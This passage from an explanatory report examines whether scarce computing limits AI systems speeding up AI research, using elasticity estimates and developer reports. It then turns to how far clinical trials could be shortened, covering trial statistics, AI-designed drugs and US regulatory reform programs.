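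The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort. That ceiling would be high, at about 300 times today's effort if computing and labor each account for half of spending. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

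### Do useful experiments have to be large?

Whitfill and Wu use a model of research to show what depends on σ. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research computing, L is cognitive labor, and F combines K and L with the CES formula. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, a constant research effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains.

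Now suppose that AI systems do nearly all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates without limit under these conditions:

| Elasticity σ between labor and computing | Progress accelerates if | Example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, accelerates |
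| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)·λ > 1 | 0.7, does not |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, does not |

γ is computing's share of research spending, which is two thirds in the example. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a φ above 1 would mean that a fixed team of humans with a fixed set of chips could already make progress accelerate.

The table assumes that K stays fixed, but better algorithms also reduce the computing that each experiment needs. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on the subject, argues that this completely undermines the bottleneck argument. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. K and L then both grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 in every row, and thinking would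 not have to replace experiments.

The argument works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay informative. If an experiment must be close in size to the largest training run, better algorithms don't let a developer run more experiments. They make the largest model more capable, but each experiment still needs the same fraction of the computing power used to train it. A developer with nine times the computing power of its largest run can do nine full-size experiments, however good its algorithms are.

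Some evidence suggests that the size of experiments matters. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, a member of a University of Chicago research team describes the team's review of past advances and its own small tests. The team found that researchers needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate the most important advances, and could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. Similarly, Gundlach and others, in a study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest.

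In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI capabilities equal

C = min(A, T)·T,

where T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms then raise capabilities only while A is below T. With T fixed, even a million brilliant AI researchers could not push capabilities past T². The past may exaggerate this dependence on size, however. Developers looked for methods that pay off in large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

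Davidson argues from history that algorithmic progress does not require large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it did not. This is a strong argument against a σ of zero, but a weaker one against a moderately low σ, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period. And if some algorithms only help in large runs, the growth of those runs may have produced part of the progress that he attributes to algorithms.

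Abundant AI labor could also make small experiments more useful. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can answer a thousand times as many questions with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but AI systems might get better at it. A developer could also stop enlarging its biggest model for a while and use every new chip for experiments. It would give up the gains from larger training runs, which is a major drawback if its rivals keep enlarging their models.

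### The fastest possible pace with today's chips

Researchers at Epoch AI took the opposite view in a passage that Forethought quotes. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for capital and labor in manufacturing. They argued that at that value, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

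Davidson reconstructs the argument by using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to calculate the maximum pace of research when computing stays fixed. He assumes computing and labor each have a share of one half. The estimate that salaries are only a third of costs suggests a computing share of two thirds, which would lower the maximum considerably.

| σ | Fastest pace, computing share one half | Fastest pace, computing share two thirds |
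|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×2 | ×1.5 |
| 0.71 | ×6 | ×3 |
| 0.83 | ×32 | ×8 |
| 0.91 | ×1,000 | ×58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones, and speed up every piece of software involved. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities, so he thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the bottleneck. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. That speedup alone would reach the ceiling for a σ of 0.71 in his version of the table. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and his own judgments about the ceiling are also informed guesses.

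He also argues that AI research has several possible routes forward, and developers need only one of them to use little computing power. They might improve training data, extrapolate from small experiments, or build better software around existing models. The fastest route would then set the pace, unlike in the weak-links model. This argument is convincing for the first gains, but it is less clear that any single route leads far enough. AI systems could run out of improvements to the surrounding software while better training methods still required large experiments.

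Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, a shortage of computing power limits progress little at first but much more as research labor grows. With the equal shares he assumes, a hundredfold increase in research labor speeds up progress 6-fold at σ = 0.83 and 10-fold at σ = 1. A hundred-thousandfold increase speeds it up 20-fold at σ = 0.83 and 316-fold at σ = 1. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements will raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

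Critics of a low σ also point out that the formula treats its two inputs alike, so with equal shares and a σ of 0.71, unlimited computing power would speed up today's researchers less than sixfold. By the same calculation, researchers who had only an abacus could have reached the absurd conclusion that modern chips, trillions of times faster, would speed up their work less than sixfold. A low σ also conflicts with the historical record. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the current era of AI, computing power for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold and research labor perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, most of the extra computing should have been nearly worthless, and the share of developers' money spent on it should have fallen, but it rose.

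Part of the answer is that equal shares for labor and computing power describe developers today, who pay very high salaries and also want more chips. An abacus team would gain almost nothing from another researcher, so labor's share would be tiny. If it were 1 percent, better chips could speed up the team's work as much as 100,000-fold even at a σ of 0.71. This answers the abacus example but doesn't explain why chips take a rising share of spending. To explain that, defenders of a low σ have to count large experiments instead of raw computing power. The number of large experiments did not grow a hundred-million-fold and may have fallen, because each one needed much more computing power. Developers then had to buy many more chips just to run as many as before. The objection therefore refutes a low σ for computing power in general, but not for experiments near the frontier.

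### Is AI progress feeding on itself yet?

A different approach is to measure the whole feedback loop without estimating σ. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as faster and faster AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. It requires that

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

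Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about 1.
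2. In past data, making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 percent. That works out to about 15 percent per point.

One point is roughly the small step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. To estimate the gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI made engineers no more productive at the start of this period. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

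Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Even if staff productivity really rose fourfold, total research effort would rise by less, because research also needs computing. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

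The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate in their paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold since developers began running so many coding models, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation makes it unlikely that acceleration was already self-sustaining on average over this period, but it is too rough to show how far acceleration was from that point.

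A shortage of experimental compute would lower the gain per point in this calculation, because each better model would have too few chips to test its ideas and so would add less to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not include such a shortage. In its model, progress accelerates if AI systems take over research tasks fast enough and need ever less computing for each task. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability. Adding a limit on experiments could only lower it.

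The simulations are also close to a threshold. The central estimate for the second condition is 1.07, and any value above 1 is enough. This estimate is growth in efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) divided by growth in research staff (0.86). Dividing instead by the growth of all research inputs, including experimental compute, for which Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of about 1.1, would lower the estimate to about 0.84.

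AI systems may run out of good ideas before they run out of computing power for experiments. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which experiments are cheap. The agents found improvements quickly at first, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved little. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they may not be typical.

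### Reports from the developers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

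Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to build their successors, as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if AI is doing much of the work needed to keep progress steady while new ideas get harder to find, or if the company is releasing models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, and because a company has little to gain from announcing that its AI has not sped up its research.

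In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic produces such figures by dividing its model research into 378 categories of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI has automated it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings for the 26 percent figure. The company publishes only total shares, so outsiders cannot check which tasks are on the list.

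Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it implies only a modest speed-up. If staff time accounts for a third of research costs, 26 percent of staff time is less than 9 percent of the total. Under Benjamin Jones's formula for automated research, with his σ of 0.5, making that 9 percent free would speed up progress by about 20 percent. A company could easily miss a change of that size in a noisy index. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months matters more than the level, because the effect would grow quickly if the share kept rising.

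Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Nobody claims that research has sped up 45 times, so writing code is no longer what holds it back. The remaining limit could be computing power for experiments, human review, a shortage of good ideas, or the time a training run takes. Much of the extra code may be of little use.

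None of these reports can show which input limits progress, because computing power and AI labor grew at the same time. If progress stays steady while both grow, either could be in short supply. To identify computing power as the limit, someone would have to hold it fixed while labor grew, or give some researchers more of it than others.

### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI workers, and how much their models contribute to technical advances. Outside estimates of training compute have been unreliable since 2024, and there are no public figures for spending on AI workers. Publishing these figures would narrow the range of estimates, but they would still show only what developers chose to do while many things were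 changing at once.

The more informative proposal is a randomized experiment. A developer would give research teams the same problem, randomly assign them different amounts of labor and experimental compute, and measure how much each team improved the algorithms. Because the assignment would be random, differences in results could not come from the best teams having asked for more compute. Hiring enough human researchers to vary labor widely would be too expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers instead.

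The table shows the research effort that the CES formula predicts when labor rises and computing stays fixed, with labor and computing given equal shares.

| σ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |

Ordinary differences between teams could hide the small gaps in the first column. With a hundred times the labor, a few teams might be enough to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1. A company with enough chips could run a hundred times as many AI workers for a trial, though no company could hire that many more human researchers. It would have to supply those chips separately from the teams' budgets for experiments. The trial would also need to last long enough for teams to change how they work, since substitution is harder at first.

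A second experiment would test whether algorithms developed using only small training runs also improve very large ones. If the gains carried over, developers could get around much of the shortage by running small experiments. Only a few companies could afford the large runs this test requires, and they would have to take the chips from work they already consider urgent.

The cheapest substitute Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be guesses about modest changes, but these managers decide every week which experiments have to wait for chips.

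## Can clinical trials be made much shorter?

A clinical trial tests a new medicine by giving it to people and seeing what happens to them. This usually takes years, whereas AI researchers can often test an idea on a small model overnight. Trials take up more of a drug's development time than laboratory discovery does, so abundant cognitive labor can bring new medicines much sooner only if it also shortens trials.

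### The three phases

In Phase I, a company gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe. In Phase II, it looks for the first evidence that the drug works in patients. In Phase III, it randomly assigns more patients to either the new drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the standard treatment. The company then submits the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States.

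The table gives averages that the trade group BIO and its partners calculated for drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | People | Average time | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | A few dozen | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Several hundred to many thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | | 1.3 years | 91% |

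The four stages take 10.5 years in total, including the gaps between trials, when companies plan and raise money for the next one. About one drug in thirteen gets through all four.

Most of the money spent on developing a drug also goes to trials. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, cites a 2024 report for the US government in which laboratory and animal work costs about $12 million per drug, or 7 percent of the total, and Phase III costs about $90 million. Other figures in the essay imply about $27 million for Phases I and II together. These amounts exclude the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. Estimates that include both reach $4.5 billion per approved drug.

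### Where the years go

Part of a trial's length is biological, because a drug needs time to act and a disease takes time to get better or worse. The rest goes to recruiting patients, paperwork and official review. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives figures for several of these delays.

| Step | Current length in the United States |
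|---|---|
| From asking the FDA for advice to applying for a first human trial | 380 days on average |
| FDA review of that application | 30 days |
| Ethics review and contracts with hospitals | Up to 13 months |
| Getting one hospital ready to enroll patients | Often over 160 days, against a recommended 90 |

Companies use some of the 380 days for animal tests and for working out how to make the drug, as well as for paperwork. But some of those tests are unnecessary. HHS found that companies unsure of the rules often submit more data than the FDA wants. It also found that 45 percent of the changes companies made to their trial plans after starting were at least partly avoidable. AI systems could help with both problems right away, because the work is mostly reading rules and checking plans.

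Recruitment depends more on people. According to HHS, fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent are willing to. Their doctors may not know of a suitable trial, and referring patients takes up the doctors' time. Many patients also live far from a hospital that takes part. Software that searched medical records for eligible patients would help doctors who don't know of a suitable trial, but a hospital would still need staff to run one.

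Waiting for the main result may account for little of a trial's length, as with zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Takeda began its Phase III trials in late 2023. Dermatology Times (2025) reported in December 2025 that more than half of the patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The 16 weeks are about a tenth of the roughly 40 months from the first patient to the decision.

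The trials still had to last longer than 16 weeks. Under international guidelines, a drug that people will take for years should have safety data on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of whom have taken it for a full year. So even when a disease has a quick outcome, a drug's effects and safety take a little over a year to observe. The other two years or so went to recruitment, analysis, paperwork and review.

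### Better drugs and faster trials

In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", as he had argued in his 2024 essay. Critics have since attributed a one-year figure to him, but in the published transcript it comes from the host, Dwarkesh Patel, who said that most trials fail because the drug does not work and then supposed for the sake of argument that future trials would take a year. Later in the interview, Amodei gave a reason to expect shorter procedures: the present system developed around drugs that "barely work and often have serious side effects", and he expects AI to produce many drugs whose benefits are obvious. He also worries that those drugs will overwhelm the approval process when they arrive.

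The best-known reply is *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) by Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper. She argues that the one-year forecast is based on confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals takes just as long however good the drug is.

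Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones of older people, mostly women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug that helps the rats usually helps the women. As a result, 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 58 percent. Good predictions have not been enough to make companies eager to develop these drugs, and Teslo counts only two left in late-stage trials. The trials have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare even among people at high risk. A typical Phase III trial therefore enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs 500 million to a billion dollars.

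She also doubts that AI can learn to predict drug effects reliably without many more trials. Most models train on data from cells in dishes and from animals, which often respond differently from people. Early trials supply the missing human data, so better AI depends partly on running more of them.

### How many fractures does a trial need?

Statisticians have a standard formula that helps to settle this dispute. In a trial that counts events such as fractures or deaths, the patients who have no event reveal little about the drug. What matters is how many events occur and how they divide between the two groups. With groups of equal size, the number needed is about

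d = 4·(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln h)² ≈ 42 / (ln h)².

Here h is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. The 1.96 reflects the usual rule that a useless drug should have no more than a 5 percent chance of appearing to have an effect. The 1.28 gives the trial 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The trial needs about 330 events if the drug cuts risk by 30 percent, which makes h 0.7, and about 50 if it cuts risk by 60 percent.

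The table shows how long it would take to reach a given number of events in two imaginary trials in which all patients start on the same day. The first has 10,000 patients, and 1 percent of those without the drug break a hip each year. The second has 1,000 patients with a cancer that kills half of those without the drug within a year.

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Hip fracture trial | Cancer trial |
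|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 9.8 years | 36 months |
| 30% | 330 | 4.0 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 88 | 1.2 years | 2 months |
| 60% | 50 | 0.7 years | 1.3 months |
| 80% | 16 | 0.3 years | 0.5 months |

The second row looks much like the osteoporosis trials that Teslo describes. The fourth supports Amodei, since a trial of a drug twice as strong could take under nine months, even when the outcome is rare. Teslo and Amodei partly mean different things by a better drug. The formula includes how well a drug works but not how likely it is to work. Trials can therefore be far shorter if AI produces much stronger drugs, but each will take as long as before if AI only gets better at picking drugs that work about as well as today's.

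Osteoporosis drugs have less room for such gains than the table implies. Doctors can already prescribe drugs that prevent many fractures, so a new drug usually has to beat an old one. If the old drug halves the fracture rate, a trial with 10,000 patients would need about eight years to show that a new drug cuts the remaining risk by 30 percent, and 1.4 years to show a 60 percent cut. But a further 60 percent cut may be impossible for any drug, because bone takes months to grow stronger and many fractures depend on how often people fall, which no bone drug can change.

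A company also has to choose the size of its trial before it knows how strong the drug is. If it plans for 50 events and the drug cuts risk by only 30 percent, the trial has about a one in four chance of detecting the benefit. To avoid this, the company can plan a large trial, check the results partway through, and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, but it still has to set up and pay for the large trial.

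Enrolling more people also saves time, because twice as many patients produce the required number of fractures in about half the time. Teslo's cost figures work out to very roughly $50,000 per patient, so halving the length of a four-year trial of 10,000 people would cost another $500 million. Enrolling more people would not help with a disease such as Alzheimer's if the drug took two years to make a visible difference in anyone.

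### Side effects that take time to appear

A short trial can prove that a strong drug works but miss its harmful side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect at least once, a trial needs about 3/p people on the drug, where p is the share of people it affects. A side effect that affects one person in a thousand requires 3,000. In the cancer example, 150 patients could show a 60 percent cut in deaths within about ten months. Only 75 of them would receive the drug, so the trial would be likely to miss any side effect much rarer than one in 25.

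Patients and regulators often accept that uncertainty for a drug that treats a deadly cancer, but they are much less willing to accept it for a pill that healthy people take for decades. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Merck reported that the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, so a one-year trial could have missed it no matter how many people took part.

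AI might predict some of these harms from a drug's structure or from records of similar drugs. It could also detect them sooner after approval by monitoring millions of medical records, so regulators could approve some drugs earlier and keep checking their safety. But patients would then bear risks that trial volunteers now bear, and someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

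Drugs that AI helped to design have so far done well in Phase I and about as well as other drugs afterward. In a 2024 count, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had passed Phase I but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II, which is compatible with the usual rate of 29 percent. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also reports that the early advantage might not last. This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing a safe molecule with drug-like properties than at predicting whether it will affect the disease.

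AI's most complete success at both tasks is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI systems suggested which protein to block and designed the molecule that blocks it. In a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

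That is encouraging, because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, and the trial mainly tested safety. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems. The older drugs for this disease had to be shown to work over 52 weeks, and rentosertib probably will too. Insilico took about 18 months to go from the target to a molecule ready for further testing, far faster than usual, but the trials have taken years.

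Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. Its trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and it beat a rival pill in a direct comparison. BioSpace describes it as designed with AI. Others dispute the label because Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold the drug to Takeda for $4 billion, found it with software that mostly simulates the physics of how molecules bind. The Century of Biology calls such arguments unproductive, but the label affects how much can be learned about AI from the drug. Approval in March would show that computation can help find an excellent drug, but not that language models or other recent systems can.

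Several other candidates have failed. An eczema treatment from BenevolentAI did no better than placebo in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped its drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They found few AI-derived medicines beyond Phase II, although investors have put more than 40 billion dollars into the field this decade.

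The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. The Century of Biology notes that this number has not risen meaningfully even though DNA sequencing and many other laboratory methods have become enormously cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt that cheaper discovery is enough to increase approvals. It is much weaker evidence about current AI, because a drug that entered Phase I in 2024 would on average reach the market around 2034.

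A higher success rate would matter even if no trial became shorter. If 58 percent of drugs passed Phase II instead of 29 percent, the same number of Phase I trials would lead to twice as many approvals. Companies would also have to run twice as many Phase III trials, which are the most expensive kind, and only a limited number of large firms can run many at once. At least one large manufacturer already faces the jam that Amodei fears. The head of another drug company recalls offering it a promising academic drug and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to test.

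### What the pandemic showed

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how fast trials can go. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorized it on December 11, less than eight months later. The companies started each phase before the previous one had ended. They and their rivals also expanded production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, in many cases with government money. Regulators reviewed the data as it arrived.

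The rapid spread of the virus also shortened the trial. About 43,000 people joined the main trial, and by mid-November 170 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, 162 on placebo and eight on the vaccine. That was more than enough to prove that the vaccine worked. The last thing the companies had to wait for was safety data, because the FDA had asked for at least two months of follow-up on half of the participants. The trial was still too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation that doctors later found, mostly in young men, after millions of people had received vaccines of this type.

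The British RECOVERY trial shows that even a drug with a modest effect can be tested quickly. In March 2020, researchers began testing existing medicines on hospital patients with Covid-19, using short forms and one simple plan in about 175 hospitals. By June they knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a sixth. Detecting such a weak effect required many deaths, and the comparison included almost 1,600. These accumulated quickly because about a quarter of the patients died within 28 days and the hospitals enrolled thousands of them in weeks. This supports Teslo's claim that organization matters as much as the drug, at least when the outcome comes quickly.

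Both cases had advantages that are hard to repeat. Money was hardly a constraint, volunteers were plentiful, and hospitals and officials put one disease ahead of nearly everything else, a priority they could not have given to every drug.

### Australia's system and two American programs

Australia has long had a faster way to start early trials. An ethics committee, which includes or consults scientists, reviews the plan. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial but does not review the plan. According to HHS, a trial there can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan. Teslo estimates from informal interviews that Australian sites give patients the first dose about twice as fast as American ones. The system saves months at the start of Phase I but does not shorten the wait for outcomes in later phases.

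The United States responded to competition from Australia and China with Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS announced in June 2026. The FDA will specify the minimum data required for a first human trial, which it expects to save 6 to 12 months. In a pilot program, approved research institutions will help companies prepare applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives. The agency may also require a single ethics review for each trial that runs at many hospitals. Its draft guidance explains when one large trial with supporting evidence can be enough for approval. Accepting one main trial instead of two would save more money than time, since companies often run both simultaneously.

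HHS estimates that the program could halve the time it takes to conduct US trials, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The specific measures fall well short of that, since a saving of 6 to 12 months is only 5 to 10 percent of the average 10.5 years. Chew and Hauke point out in *Beyond The IND Clock* that the FDA's 30-day review was never the main problem and that the plan leaves most of the delay in hospital contracts and preparation untouched. An executive at an AI trial company adds that faster review does not fix a badly designed trial (Bilodeau 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*).

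A more ambitious program, SURPASS, began on September 30. It will fund teams for five years to test drugs without separate phases, analyze the data continuously and automate routine work. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* that the department is considering ending the phased system. In *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026), the program's manager said she saw no reason it could not cut costs tenfold and time by half or more. These are goals, and no team has yet tested a drug this way under the program.

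Parts of the approach are well established. If four drugs for the same disease each need 500 patients and a comparison group of 500, separate trials would enroll 4,000 people in total, while one trial with a shared comparison group would enroll 2,500. Running the phases as one continuous trial would also remove the gaps between them, which can last many months.

Replacing some patients with computer simulations is more controversial. *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), a statement from the physicians' group Doctors for America, warns that rare or delayed harms can be found only by observing real patients, and that smaller trials could miss them until a drug is in wide use. It also objects that the government has not published standards for when a model may replace human data. The first objection applies to any shortened trial. Researchers could address the second by simulating trials already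 under way, recording the predictions in advance, and comparing them with the real results.

### Surrogate endpoints

For slow diseases, surrogate endpoints save the most time. These are quickly measured markers, such as bone density, that regulators accept in place of the outcomes that matter to patients. One successful example is the amount of HIV in the blood, which changes within weeks of treatment. Measuring it let companies prove in months that new drugs worked, without waiting for patients to fall ill or die.

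The gain for osteoporosis could be enormous because every patient has a bone density to measure, while only one in a hundred in the example above breaks a hip each year. For an outcome that everyone has, each group needs about

n = 2·(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 21 / δ²

patients, where δ is the difference between the groups divided by the normal spread between patients. If a new drug raises bone density by half a standard deviation more than the old one, δ is 0.5 and each group needs 84 people. A trial of 168 people could then replace one of 10,000, although the company would still need about 1,500 for the safety data.

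A drug may improve the marker without helping the patient, as fluoride did. In an American trial published in 1990, four years of fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35 percent, yet women who took it had roughly three times as many fractures outside the spine as women on placebo. The new bone was dense but weak. Researchers can therefore trust a marker only after comparing it with real outcomes in many earlier trials, and even then it may not predict outcomes for a drug that works in a new way.

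AI could find new markers and analyze old trials quickly, but the analysis is often the easy part. Teslo studied a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. The main delays came from data scattered among many companies, a lack of funding for work that would benefit every competitor, and a slow, opaque approval process.

The choice of endpoint also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA used surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumors, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. Blood cancers differ in other ways, for instance because doctors can sample them with a needle, so the endpoint probably does not explain the whole gap. But it plausibly explains some of it, since a company whose trial ends sooner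 has more years left to sell the drug under patent. If AI made discovery cheap but did not change trials, research would probably shift even further toward diseases with quick outcomes and away from conditions such as aging.

### How short could a whole program be?

The table combines these savings in three imaginary programs for drugs that work. In all three, AI does the planning and writing, trials can start as quickly as in Australia, and regulators review data as they arrive. The fracture trial has 10,000 patients and tests a drug that cuts risk by 30 percent.

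| Step | Quick outcome, such as psoriasis | Fractures | Bone density accepted instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and start | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Early trials to find the dose | 0.75 years | 0.75 years | 0.75 years |
| Recruitment for the main trial | 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 1 year | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| Final review | 0.25 years | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |
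| Total | 3 years | 6 years | 4 years |

The individual entries are rough guesses, but judging by the totals, the average of 10.5 years could fall by about half, and by more than two thirds where outcomes appear quickly. Cutting the total to one year would require a drug with a large, fast effect and a regulator willing to accept a few months of safety data, as the FDA did for the Covid-19 vaccines. Accepting so little safety data may be reasonable for a cure for a fatal cancer, but it is hard to justify for a blood pressure drug that people may take for forty years.

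Most of the time saved in the table comes from rules, contracts and recruitment. Cheap cognitive labor can do much of that work, but hospitals, companies and governments first have to agree to change how they run trials. The time left in the fracture column is mostly waiting, and only a much stronger drug or a reliable marker would shorten it.

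## Do permits and human approval set a lasting limit?

Shorter clinical trials depend partly on the consent of regulators and hospitals, and much of the physical economy also depends on human approval. More workers or machines can't replace a required building permit, so in the CES formula the elasticity of substitution between the permit and everything else is zero. This makes institutional limits stricter than physical ones while they last. But people can remove them much faster than they can build a power plant, because an official can grant a permit, or a legislature can abolish the requirement, overnight.

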